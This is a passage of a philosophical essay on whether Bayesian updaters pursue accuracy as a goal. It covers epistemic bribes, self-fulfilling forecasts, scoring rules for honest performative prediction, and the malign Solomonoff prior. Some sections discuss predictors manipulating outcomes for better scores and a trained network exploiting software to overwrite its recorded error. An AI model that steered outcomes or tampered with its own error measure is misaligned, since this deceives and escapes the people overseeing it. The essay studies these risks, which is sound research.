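| 0, 0, 1 (jump to a conclusion) | 0.933 | infinite |

A rule's response to heads matters only if the coin lands heads. Before the toss, the updater gives credences of 0.067, 0.167 and 0.267 to heads together with each of the three hypotheses. The best response to heads is the one with the lowest penalty when the hypotheses are weighted by these numbers. They are the posteriors multiplied by 0.5, so weighting by the posteriors gives the same best response. Under a proper score, that response is to adopt the posteriors. The same reasoning applies to tails, and adding the two cases proves the result for the whole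 rule.

*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) connects this proof to an older one by P. M. Brown about practical decisions. In Brown's proof, an agent will learn something and then act. Whatever her utilities, she expects to do at least as well by acting on conditionalised credences as on any others. The accuracy argument replaces her acts with credences and her utilities with accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* gives a version for a single piece of evidence. If the prior gives the evidence positive probability and the score is strictly proper, every response other than conditionalising has a higher expected penalty.

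The theorem counts against rules that people defend. Douven has explored one that gives a bonus to whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. In Pettigrew's example, an urn contains either two violet balls and one green or two green and one violet, and we draw a violet ball. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives a credence of 0.667 to the hypothesis that the urn is mostly violet. Douven's rule, with a bonus of 0.1, gives 0.722. The expected Brier penalty over the two hypotheses is 0.444 for Bayes' rule and 0.451 for Douven's, so Bayes' rule is slightly more accurate in expectation. Douven thinks such a rule can have other advantages that make up for its flaws, at least in some situations.

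Besides a proper score, the result assumes that the learner knows in advance which observations are possible and learns exactly which one occurs. The expected accuracy is also calculated from the updater's own prior, so an updater with an unreasonable prior will expect conditionalisation to make it accurate and may be badly wrong.

The most important assumption here is that adopting a credence doesn't affect what the credence is about. Konek and Levinstein (2019), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, trace it to Savage's theory of practical decisions, which has the same restriction. They illustrate what happens when the restriction is ignored with someone who decides every evening whether to turn on the oven, and who treats "I eat well" and "I go hungry" as facts that her choice won't influence. Leaving the oven off saves gas in either case, so she leaves it off every night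 and goes hungry.

Like the result about minimising F, the theorem alone does not show that the updater has a goal, because the updater never compares the four rules. Still, the updater behaves just as a seeker of accuracy would, and one might think that having the goal is nothing more than behaving this way. To test that view, we need a situation in which a seeker of accuracy would act differently from the updater.

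### The garden

Hilary Greaves described such a case in 2013. Emily is walking through a garden where a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. Each of them will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her. Emily knows all this, and she needs a credence about whether there is a child in front of her and about whether each of the other ten will come out.

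If she is certain that the child she sees is there, x is 1 and each of the other ten children has an even chance of coming out. Her best option is then a credence of 0.5 for each of the ten, which adds a Brier penalty of 0.25 per child whether or not the child comes out, for a total of 2.5. If she instead gives credence 0 to the child in plain view, the other ten are certain to come out. She can be certain of that too, so her only penalty is 1, for being wrong about the first child.

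For x between 0 and 1, the expected total is (1 − x)² for the first child plus 10 × (x/2) × (1 − x/2) for the others, which Konek and Levinstein simplify to 1 + 3x − 1.5x².

| Credence in the visible child | Penalty for that credence | Expected penalty for the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.475 | 1.285 |
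| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The expected total inaccuracy keeps falling as the believer's credence in the visible child drops from 1 to 0, so even a little doubt about that child improves expected accuracy. This depends on the number of children in the summerhouse. With four, every credence in the visible child gives the same expected total of 1, and with three it is better to believe in the visible child.

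Under the logarithmic score, a credence of 0 in the visible child has an infinite penalty, so nobody who cared about that score would go that low. But she would still lower her credence to about 0.06, which gives an expected total penalty of 4.16, compared with 10 × ln 2, or 6.93, if she believes her eyes. Konek and Levinstein note that for any measure of accuracy, one can construct a case in which sacrificing accuracy about one proposition improves expected accuracy overall.

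Conditionalisation requires a credence of 1 in anything the evidence includes. An updater that has observed the child therefore has a credence of 1 that the child is there, and it incurs the penalty of 2.5. It doesn't take the bribe because it has no step that could consider it. Its calculation contains the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis and nothing about the effects of the credence it will store. An agent that wanted the lowest total penalty and could set its credences would store 0.

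*Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* assumes that Emily could gain accuracy in this way, but a person who is looking at a child can't easily stop believing that the child is there. One might therefore object that nobody could set their own credences like this. The objection is weaker for a machine, because a number in memory is easy to overwrite. An engineer could add a routine that searches for the set of credences with the lowest expected total and stores it. That routine would take the bribe. It would also select an output because of what the output would bring about, so the enlarged machine would be an agent in the informal sense.

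Conditionalisation resembles the pursuit of accuracy only where belief can't affect the facts. Most coin tosses meet this condition, which is why the resemblance is so convincing. The condition also fails outside thought experiments about mind-reading children, such as when a forecast changes the outcome it predicts.

### Which way a belief should fit

Greaves took cases like Emily's to be a problem for accuracy-first epistemology, the view that accuracy is the basic good for beliefs and that the rules of rational belief are means to it. If Emily ought to believe her eyes, rational belief does not seem to be a matter of maximizing accuracy. Konek and Levinstein defend the accuracy-first view by arguing that the problem comes from confusing the evaluation of Emily's *state* of belief with the evaluation of her *act* of adopting it.

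The argument relies on direction of fit, an idea from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says "butter" and the man puts margarine in his basket, the mistake is in what he did, and he would be foolish to correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the record. The list is like a desire, which the world ought to match, and the record is like a belief, which ought to match the world.

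Konek and Levinstein conclude that an act is good to the extent that it makes the world fit our desires, while a belief is good to the extent that it fits the world. A belief gets no extra credit for causing the facts that make it true. In their example, if God believes there is light when there isn't any, the belief is inaccurate, even if it then causes light. The belief becomes accurate once there is light, and its value comes only from that accuracy.

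The two evaluations give different numbers in the garden. Suppose Emily believes her eyes and has a credence of 1 for the visible child and 0.5 for each of the others. To evaluate the alternative *state*, with 0 for the visible child and 1 for the rest, she holds fixed what she now believes about the children. Its inaccuracy is then 1 for the first child and an average of 0.5 for each of the others, or 6 in total. The inaccuracy of her own state is only 2.5, so she should prefer it. To evaluate the *act* of switching, she takes into account that the children would respond. The total is then 1, so if accuracy is all she cares about, she should prefer to switch even though she should also prefer her current state to the alternative.

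Konek and Levinstein argue that only the first preference concerns epistemic rationality. Evaluating the act is a practical matter, "whether you care primarily about accuracy or apple pie". A person could make their beliefs more accurate by building a particle accelerator or reading their sister's diary, but respecting her privacy isn't epistemically irrational. They add that the notion of an act of believing is unstable. Suppose Emily could reach the same credences by flipping either of two mental switches, and the children responded to only one of them. She would have a reason to prefer one switch to the other, but that reason has little to do with what she ought to believe.

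This seems right about the person who believes her eyes. Emily is harder to criticise once she has taken the bribe. She now has credence 0 in the visible child and 1 in each of the others, and by those credences her expected penalty is 0, the best possible. To avoid approving of her, Konek and Levinstein add a principle that she should defer to the objective chances when she knows them. She knows the chance that the visible child is there is 1, so she should recognise that credence 1 in all eleven children would be more accurate than her own state. They concede that the principle isn't fully general, since someone could design a bribe for having false beliefs about the chances themselves.

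Direction of fit can also be defined by what a state does instead of how to judge it. Konek and Levinstein quote Michael Smith's version, on which a belief that p tends to disappear when its holder perceives that not p, while a desire that p tends to persist and to make its holder bring p about. By this test, the updater's credences are entirely belief-like. After a run of tails, the updater lowers its credence in the 0.8 hypothesis and does nothing to make the coin land heads. Lloyd Humberstone instead explains the difference between beliefs and desires by a background intention, which for beliefs is the intention not to believe p if p is false. An updater has no such intention, so on this version its credences would not have the direction of fit of beliefs. That is one more reason to prefer a reading like Anscombe's, which doesn't build a goal into the definition of belief.

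### What "expected accuracy" measures

Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, finds a problem in the theorem itself. In ordinary decision theory, an option's expected utility is how good we can expect things to be if we take it. If Emily denies that the visible child is there, she can expect a penalty of 1. But the quantity that Greaves and Wallace's kind of theorem minimises is 6 for this option, a penalty Emily doesn't expect under any circumstances. The two quantities are equal when belief can't affect the facts, so the difference is easy to miss.

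Carr thinks this leaves a dilemma. If we use the ordinary quantity, we can still treat rational belief as the pursuit of accuracy, but we have to give up conditionalisation in cases like Emily's. The other quantity lets us keep conditionalisation, but we lose the explanation of why anyone should follow it. Carr prefers the second option, and warns that the rules will be "uninterpreted formalism" until someone explains what they measure and why it matters. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, similarly argue that philosophers have conflated two different projects, and that the requirement of propriety cannot be true in epistemic decision theory as Blackwell and Drucker think it should be understood.

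Konek and Levinstein answer that conditionalisation is a good means of achieving accuracy in the right way. They compare two strategies for buying your partner a birthday present. You could give her socks and a pill that makes her want socks, or you could pay attention to her and buy what she already wants. The pill will probably produce a better match between present and desire, but people who buy presents usually want to match the present to the desires the person already has.

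The comparison does explain that the 6 measures how badly the alternative credences fit the world as Emily now finds it. But it doesn't restore the claim that conditionalising is the best way to end up with accurate beliefs, and Carr's opponents accept that it isn't. So neither side's position implies that a conditionaliser is trying to be as accurate as possible, although they disagree about whether the accuracy-first project succeeds.

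Carr reports Michael Caie's argument that pursuing accuracy can make it rational to have credences that violate the laws of probability. Consider the sentence "My credence in this sentence is below 0.5". If my credence in it is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, and I can be certain of its negation. My Brier penalty for the two credences is then 0.25, but they add up to 1.5. The best I could do with credences that add up to 1 is to have 0.5 in each, for a penalty of 0.5. Someone who cared only about accuracy would choose the first pair. An updater would never have those credences, because its rescaling step makes the total 1 even when that makes them less accurate.

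Selim Berker objects to the trade in the garden, where Emily accepts one false belief in return for ten accurate ones. He compares this with the familiar complaint that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons by sacrificing one person for the benefit of others. On his view, propositions are separate too, so whether Emily should believe that the visible child is there depends on her evidence about that child, even if the belief would make her other beliefs less accurate. Not everyone shares this intuition, and *Counterfactualism Handout* defends a norm that many philosophers reject because they worry it permits such trades.

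An updater conforms to Berker's separation, since its credence in the visible child doesn't depend on what that credence would do for the other ten. Treating this as eleven goals, each of them accuracy about one child, would create a conflict, because denying that the visible child is there would serve ten of the goals and damage one. An updater has no part that settles such a conflict, and it ends up with the same credences as it would if there were none.

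### The claim that belief aims at truth

Bernard Williams popularized the slogan that beliefs aim at truth, and Carr describes a version of it as widely accepted. If the slogan is literally true, anything with beliefs has at least one aim. One could then maintain that an updater has no goals only by denying that its probabilities are beliefs.

When we imagine that it is raining, or assume it for the sake of argument, we treat it as true, as we do when we believe it. David Velleman argues that belief differs because it involves treating a proposition as true with the aim of getting the truth right. He allows that the believer need not intend this, and that the aim can belong to the mental systems that form her beliefs, if their job is to regulate those beliefs for truth.

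David Owens argued in 2003 that believing, unlike guessing, is not purposive in any interesting sense. A quiz contestant who guesses the date of a battle aims at the truth, but she can weigh that aim against others, for instance by guessing quickly to save time or keeping quiet to avoid embarrassment. We can't decide in the same way that a question deserves only a quick belief.

The garden case supports him. Suppose Emily only has to write down guesses, which will be graded together by their Brier score, and the children respond to what she writes. She would readily put 0 for the visible child, and nobody would think her confused, because she is aiming for a good total. But she seems unable to *believe* that there is no child, and if she managed it by some trick, we would think her beliefs had gone wrong. That is hard to explain if she aims at accuracy in her beliefs the same way she does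 in her guesses.

Velleman could reply that belief aims at truth one proposition at a time, or that mental systems pursue the aim only by responding to evidence. Either reply might save the claim that human belief aims at truth. But both make the aim much less like a goal, because a system with a goal normally uses other means to reach it when they are available. There is also a simpler explanation for why an updater only responds to evidence, which is that its rule includes no other way to become more accurate.

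### Goals, standards and purposes

Suppose Anscombe's detective gets a bonus for an accurate record. She has written "butter", but then notices margarine in the man's basket. She could correct the record, or she could wait until he looks away and swap the margarine for butter. If an accurate record is all she wants, and the swap is easier, she will make the swap. We can then tell that accuracy is her *goal*, because she uses whatever means would produce it.

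Her client would be appalled, because he wants to know what the man buys. He judges the record by whether it matches what the man would have bought without interference. This standard applies to the record even though a sheet of paper has no goals. It would also apply if the client replaced the detective with a camera above the till. A blurred picture would be bad even though the camera wasn't trying to take a clear one.

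The camera's manufacturer had a *purpose* in making it, perhaps to help shops catch thieves. That purpose explains why the camera has a lens and a shutter, but it needn't match the client's standard. The camera would take the same pictures if the manufacturer had wanted only to win a design prize.

Accuracy is a standard we can apply to a pure updater, for example by grading its credences with the Brier score. The theorem shows that conditionalising is the best rule by this standard, judged from the updater's own prior, when its beliefs don't affect the facts. Konek and Levinstein's account fits this reading, since they hold that epistemic rationality concerns which states are good or bad for a person to be in, not what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* fits it too, because it treats these norms as primarily governing states,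 though they also cover activities such as gathering evidence. Leitgeb and Pettigrew derive the Bayesian rules from the norm that an agent ought to minimise the inaccuracy of her beliefs, so they start from a person to whom the norm applies. Someone can also apply that norm to a table of credences from outside, as the client does with the photograph.

The updater's refusal of the bribe in the garden example is compatible with a narrower goal, which is to be accurate *by fitting its credences to the evidence*. (Abram Demski uses the term "partial agency" for systems that pursue a result by some routes and ignore others.) But a system with that goal would have to select credences because they fit, which conditionalisation does not do, and calling the fit a goal doesn't help to predict the updater. The narrower goal is more plausible for a program that searches for the credences with the lowest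 penalty, and such a search may or may not include the effects of the program's own credences on the world.

The designer might well have wanted accuracy, but she might have had another purpose. A bookmaker could build an updater to set profitable odds, and a teacher could build an identical one to explain Bayes' rule. Even a designer who wants accuracy does not always have reason to build an updater. If she wanted the lowest total penalty and knew that her machine would only ever operate in Greaves's garden, she would do better to build one that denied there was a child on the grass.

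## A predictor whose forecasts affect the outcome

The children in Greaves's garden respond to what someone believes, but outside thought experiments people more often respond to forecasts. If a trusted analyst announces that a share price will rise, people buy the share and the price rises. Machine-learning researchers call a forecast performative when it influences the outcome it predicts.

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story by Abram Demski, explores whether a system that only predicts will come to steer the world towards outcomes that are easy to predict. The machine in the story learns only to predict better, and people act on its forecasts. An intern worries that several different forecasts would each come true if the machine made them, so it would have to pick one somehow. A mathematician thinks the machine only ever adjusts its output towards what it has observed,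 and could keep cycling between predictions as easily as settle on a self-fulfilling one. An economist compares it to a prediction market, in which traders may profit by making the world more chaotic. The story does not endorse any of these views.

### A forecast of a bank failure

Suppose a newspaper prints a forecast p of the chance that a bank will fail. The higher the forecast, the more readers withdraw their money, so the chance of failure is

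f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

If the newspaper prints 0.2, the chance is 0.26, so the forecast was too low. If it then prints 0.26 for the next similar bank, the chance is 0.308. Each correction removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 needs no correction, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. It is a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still correct once its own influence on the outcome is counted.

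| Forecast | Chance of failure | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.196 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.196 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.100 |

The expected penalty is 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p², which is highest at 0.5, the only accurate forecast. A system that chooses p for the best expected score therefore reports 0 or 1, although the true chances are then 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. Both reports get the same expected score, but reporting 1 leads to nine banks in ten failing.

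A pure updater doesn't publish anything, so suppose a clerk copies its credence into the newspaper. If its hypotheses treat bank failures like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, its credence will follow the proportion of banks that have failed so far. That proportion also tends towards 0.5, but it moves very slowly because old failures count as much as new ones. Halving its distance from 0.5 typically takes about 32 times as many banks.

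The updater approaches 0.5 as it would approach the bias of a real coin, and it never works out that a forecast of 0 would score better. The score maximiser compares forecasts by what would happen if it made them, so it is an agent in the informal sense. An experiment could distinguish the two by making readers calmer, so that the chance of failure becomes 0.3 + 0.4p. The fixed point is still 0.5, and the updater's forecasts still settle there. But the score maximiser switches from an extreme forecast to 0.5, because an extreme forecast now has an expected penalty of 0.30 instead of 0.10. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of adaptation as their criterion for agency.

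### Learning in one direction

In *Partial Agency* (2019), Demski asks why learning processes produce systems that optimise accuracy only by changing their beliefs to match the world, and never by changing the world to match their beliefs. This is one kind of partial agency, in which a system pursues a result through only some channels. Another is myopia, where the system pursues good results in the current round and ignores later ones.

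In the bank example, the forecast affects the expected penalty through two channels. It may be closer to or further from the true chance of failure, and it changes that chance. At a forecast of 0.4, the chance of failure is 0.42. If we hold that chance fixed, the penalty falls at a rate of 0.04 as the forecast p increases, so a learner that follows this slope raises its forecast and ends up at 0.5. If we include the forecast's effect on readers, the penalty rises at a rate of 0.12, so a learner that follows the full slope lowers its forecast and ends up at 0. *Partial Agency* mentions the name "stop-gradients" (a gradient is a slope) for leaving out a channel in this way.

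Ordinary training on past outcomes does not account for the forecast's effect on the outcome. The learner raises its predicted probability of failure when a bank fails and lowers it when a bank survives, but neither outcome shows what would have happened under a different forecast.

Demski's main argument concerns forecasts that affect later data. Suppose a neural network could make a slightly worse forecast on Monday that would make Tuesday's outcome much easier to predict. Monday's loss weakens the parts of the network that produced the bad forecast, while Tuesday's gain strengthens the parts that produced Tuesday's forecast, whether or not they contributed to Monday's. The parts that do best are therefore those that avoid Monday's loss and still share in Tuesday's gain, and Demski compares them to parasites. The manipulation might survive if the same parts produced both forecasts, but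 he considers that arrangement fragile.

The argument also applies to the hypotheses in an updater. Suppose hypothesis M gives Monday's result a probability of 0.4, while hypothesis N gives it 0.5. M's odd forecast changes what the newspaper prints, which makes Tuesday's outcome so obvious that both hypotheses give it 0.99. Otherwise they would both have given it 0.6. N's total likelihood for the two days is 0.5 × 0.99, or 0.495, compared with 0.30 if M's forecast had not affected the newspaper. M's total is 0.396, so its odds relative to N have fallen by a fifth. Conditionalisation favours a hypothesis for predicting better than its rivals, but not for making prediction easier for all of them.

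Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that bring rewards, does track how earlier choices help later ones. Demski had tended to assume that every agent would eventually become a full agent, one that uses all the channels available to it. The argument about separate examples led him to tentatively suggest that selection processes produce partial agency by default. Learning needs repeated attempts with feedback, so it always divides the world into episodes to some extent.

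However, the argument about later data doesn't cover the bank, where a forecast influences the outcome used to grade it. There, the way the learner calculates its corrections matters, as Byrnes discusses in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021). Backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting neural networks, calculates slopes through the operations the programmer intended, so its corrections don't account for effects that pass through the outside world. A learner that tries small changes and keeps whatever improves its score can pick up those effects. Byrnes is mainly worried about programs that corrupt the memory holding the correct answers, but the point also applies to the bank. With enough trials at each forecast, a trial-and-error learner would end up at 0 or 1 even if it had no model of the newspaper's readers.

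Wei Dai objected, in the first comment on Demski's essay, that training on separate examples makes a learner myopic but doesn't necessarily make it optimise in one direction. Training might produce a network that makes its own plans to get a low number into the memory location that stores its measured error. For a long time, the easiest way to do this would be to answer well, so training would preserve the network. Once it understood its computer well enough, it could output a string that exploits a flaw in the software and overwrites the number. The exploit can happen within a single example, so even a network that ignores later examples could carry it out.

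Another commenter replied that training would more likely produce simpler aims, just as evolution gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a desire to spread their DNA. Dai answered that a network that aimed directly at the stored number would outperform those with simpler aims, given varied enough data and enough computing power. Demski accepted that the two properties are not equivalent and that myopia may be the weaker one.

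A pure updater stores no measure of its error, so it has no such number to overwrite. Dai's objection is about training processes that search through many possible programs and may find one with a goal. The nearest equivalent for an updater would be a hypothesis that contained a planner.

### Whether a predictor has to know about itself

One disagreement about Demski's story was whether the machine would need to recognise itself to make self-fulfilling forecasts. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that by default the machine would be a kind of dualist. Its model of the world might include an object called Predict-O-Matic that is usually right, but it would treat that object like any other. It could not use its own forecast as a premise while still working it out. It would need special code to have what Maxwell called an "ego".

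Evan Hubinger disagreed, because machine learning tends to favour simple models. If the data force the machine to model its own behaviour, reusing its prediction machinery is simpler than storing a second copy in its knowledge of the world. Maxwell replied that a machine can have this machinery without knowing how it works, just as people have brains but still need neuroscience to find out how brains work.

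Demski pointed out that forecasts can become self-fulfilling even if nothing is searching for self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose someone keeps asking a machine what she will do, and often does what it predicts. Its forecasts make her behaviour slightly more regular, the machine learns the new regularities, and its next forecasts make her behaviour more regular still.

In an example from Byrnes, people secretly observe a learner's expectations about share prices, which it doesn't publish. They buy when it expects a rise, which pushes the price up, but do nothing when it expects a fall, because they don't like betting on falls. Its expectations of falls are therefore wrong much more often than its expectations of rises, and it gradually stops expecting falls. In this case the distortion arises because the learner doesn't know that its expectations affect prices. One of Byrnes's remedies is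 to tell it what people are doing, so that it can attribute the rises to their purchases.

Similarly, the updater in the bank example reaches a self-fulfilling forecast even though its hypotheses treat failures as coin tosses and don't mention the newspaper. It gets no indication that anything is wrong. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that this is typical, because a forecast that makes itself true produces no error signal. When a program predicts a crime hotspot, the police send extra patrols there and record more crime than they otherwise would, even if no more crime takes place. Likewise, once the newspaper prints 0.5, half the banks fail, so the updater's record looks perfect, although nine banks in ten would survive if the newspaper printed 0.

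The updater would not become a score maximiser even if it knew how readers respond and that the clerk prints its credence. It could not consistently have a credence of 0.3, because it would know that printing 0.3 makes the chance 0.34. Credences of 0 and 1 are inconsistent for the same reason. The only consistent credence is 0.5, the solution to p = 0.1 + 0.8p. Bayes' rule doesn't provide a way to solve this equation, but the solution doesn't depend on how well any forecast would score.

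### Scoring rules for honest forecasts

If a system chooses its forecasts to get a good score, changing the scoring rule might make it honest. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, investigate this possibility for a human or machine expert that knows how its forecasts affect events. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the expert believes once the forecast has been made.

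The best-scoring forecast is generally not a fixed point (a forecast that matches the probabilities it brings about). Under mild assumptions about how the influence of forecasts varies from case to case, the two almost never coincide, except possibly when the best-scoring forecast gives some outcome a probability of zero. Under a proper scoring rule, a small departure from the honest forecast lowers the expected score very little, while the resulting change in the outcome usually raises it by more.

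For example, suppose the chance of failure is 0.24 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast. An honest forecast of 0.3 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.210. A forecast of 0.23 lowers the chance to 0.286 and the penalty to 0.207. Stronger influence can make the misstatement much larger. If the chance rises linearly with the forecast, with a slope above 0.5, the best forecast under the Brier score is always 0 or 1. The logarithmic score rules out those extremes, but the best forecast can still be dishonest. For the original bank, with its slope of 0.8, the best forecasts under this score are about 0.04 and 0.96, which lead to true chances of 0.13 and 0.87.

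Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with the Brier score. Their two-outcome simulations use linear relationships of this kind, including the one in the bank example, and the best-scoring forecast was sometimes quite inaccurate even when forecasts had little influence. For forecasts over five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear relationships and solved 948 within the time limit. The best-scoring list of five probabilities was on average 0.10 from the true list and 0.15 from the fixed point. These calculations for an ideal score maximiser in a toy setting show how large the incentive to misreport can be, but not whether any trained system would respond to it.

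If there are only two outcomes and we know a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events, we can design a proper scoring rule whose best forecast is as close to honest as we like. For the bank, we could use a rule whose penalty for a small error grows in proportion to e¹⁰⁰ᵖ. The best forecast is then 0.54, and the true chance is 0.532. But a small error near 2/3 is penalised about 17 million times as heavily as an equal error near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with this kind of guarantee has a similar imbalance, and they doubt that anyone could use such a rule in practice. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, because the expert can misstate the probabilities in a direction that is hardly penalised and still push events towards a better score.

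*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a different solution, which is to make two or more predictors compete. They forecast what would happen under each action a decision maker might take, and each gains only by being more accurate than the others. A predictor therefore gains nothing by steering the decision towards a predictable action, since its rivals could predict the result just as easily. The paper proves that predictors in such a zero-sum competition have no incentive to influence which action the decision maker takes, and that only zero-sum competition makes this possible. In a toy experiment, models trained this way did not learn to steer, even where the environment encouraged it. The training also removed steering from a model that already did it, more quickly and thoroughly than removing the incentive did.

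The hypotheses in a pure updater already compete on these terms, as M and N did.

### What selects a fixed point

Some situations have more than one fixed point. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, readers withdraw money in such a way that the chance of a bank run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-fulfilling. If the newspaper starts with a forecast of 0.5 and repeatedly corrects it, it ends up at 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, it ends up at 0.9. The fixed point at 0.6 is unstable, like a ball balanced on a ridge between two valleys. The starting point therefore decides whether runs are rare or common, and the correction process doesn't prefer either result. Lacking a goal does not make the process harmless, since the forecasts that settle at 0.9 still cause runs.

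A system that wanted the lowest Brier penalty would report 1. The chance of a run would then be 0.946 and the penalty 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 0.1. Even if the system had to be honest, it would still prefer some fixed points to others. Fixed points of 0.1 and 0.9 have equal Brier penalties of 0.09, while 0.6 has a penalty of 0.24. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under a strictly proper score, a fixed point that lies between others is never the best one. A system that picked 0.1 over 0.6 because 0.1 scored better would be pursuing a goal, even though its forecast would be perfectly accurate.

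*Predictors as Agents* originally argued that a powerful predictor would make choices of this kind. In its example, Bob works at an AI lab, suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him, and consults the lab's predictor. If the predictor says that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it says that she will support him, he tries to make peace, and she supports him. The paper claimed that the predictor would choose whichever future was simpler to predict.

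The essay's author later withdrew the argument in a note at the top. Suppose the predictor gives one future a probability of 70% and the other 30%, and these forecasts bring the futures about in the same proportions. The data then match the forecast, so training doesn't shift the proportions towards the second future, even if its details are easier to predict. The author concluded that the proportions would depend on the learner's built-in bias, with more weight on simpler futures.

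Suppose a device makes each toss of the three-hypothesis coin land heads with a probability equal to an exact updater's current credence in heads. That probability is 0.5 for the first toss, and 0.62 for the second if the first lands heads. Every forecast is then correct, whatever it is. Each possible series of tosses has exactly the probability that the updater's prior gives it, so the results look the same as if someone had picked one of the three biases at random and tossed an ordinary coin with that bias.

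In the long run, the updater's credence in heads therefore approaches 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, each with probability 1/3. Tosses are hardest to predict at 0.5, where the expected Brier penalty is 0.25 instead of 0.16, but the updater is no less likely to end up there. If its prior for the fair coin had been 0.6, it would have ended up there 60% of the time. The fixed point it reaches depends on its prior and the luck of the early tosses, not on how easy the tosses are to predict.

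### Predicting one's own actions

Standard Bayesian agents have hypotheses about their environment but treat their own actions as free choices outside those hypotheses. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), an agent's hypotheses instead describe whole "universes" that include the agent, so it has credences about what it will do next as well as what it will observe. Its actions can then be evidence about other things, especially agents that resemble it.

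Their main illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an AI agent. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In classical game theory, each agent should defect, because defecting earns more points whatever the other copy does. But an agent that expects its copy to do the same as itself expects about 3 points if it cooperates and about 1 if it defects. Meulemans and colleagues have their agents reason in this second way, which follows evidential decision theory. Under that theory, the best action is the one the agent would most like to learn it had taken.

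The agent uses the points only when it plans. Its credence that the copy will cooperate, conditional on its own cooperation, would be the same if the points were reversed or removed. Meulemans and colleagues combine the predictions with a separate process that selects actions for their expected reward. Without that process, a system could be almost certain of its next action without selecting it.

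Meulemans and colleagues also rely on a guarantee that the agent's predictions will converge to the true probabilities if its hypotheses include the true universe, even when other agents are learning and changing. An updater at the newspaper could have such hypotheses, covering its own credences, the clerk and the readers. If the printed forecasts varied enough at first, it could learn the formula 0.1 + 0.8p from the results. It would then know that printing 0 would save most of the banks and improve its score. But its credence would still settle at 0.5, and the clerk would print that.

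## Solomonoff induction, whose hypotheses can contain agents

The coin updater's hypotheses are three biases, none of which can make plans. But Bayes' rule doesn't limit what can be a hypothesis. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, includes every computer program as a hypothesis. Some programs make plans, and others simulate whole worlds with planners in them. An updater of this kind could therefore have agents among its hypotheses even if its rule has no goal.

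### Every program as a hypothesis

The observations arrive as a string of 0s and 1s, which can encode anything from coin tosses to the pictures from a camera. Each program that outputs such a string is a hypothesis about what the updater will observe. A program that is ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2 to the power of −ℓ, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. In the notation of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), the prior probability that the observations begin with the string x is

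M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. The credence that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1.

Suppose for simplicity that there were only three programs, and that the observations so far are 0101.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight at the start | Weight after 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 3 | 1/8 | 0 |
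| Repeat 01 forever | 5 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| Print 0101, then 1 forever | 8 | 1/256 | 1/256 |

The second observation removes the program that only prints 0. The other two fit the data so far, so their weights are still in the ratio 8 to 1, and the credence that the next bit is 0 is 8/9. This is the striking-out form of conditionalisation, in which every likelihood is 1 or 0. In a version that Sterkenburg (2026) describes in *Solomonoff Induction*, hypotheses can also be computable rules that give probabilities, so they include the coin's three biases.

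No machine can carry out Solomonoff induction in full. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by running the predictor and always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of 0.5 or less. The predictor never learns to predict this sequence. The weights also depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. People usually reply that computers can approximate the procedure and that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these two replies are in tension.

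The update rule is as mechanical as it was for the coin, but the hypotheses are now programs, and some of them can contain agents. Arbital's introductory dialogue *Solomonoff induction* points out that the mixture includes an exact copy of the mathematician Terence Tao. That copy could choose between bets, whereas each hypothesis in the betting description of the coin was a row in a table and had no bets to choose from.

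### The malign prior argument

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents inside the hypotheses could take control of the predictions. Xu (2020) restated the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, where "malign" means the predictions would serve someone else's ends. Suppose someone uses Solomonoff induction to predict a camera's data and will base an important decision on the predictions. The argument depends on six premises.

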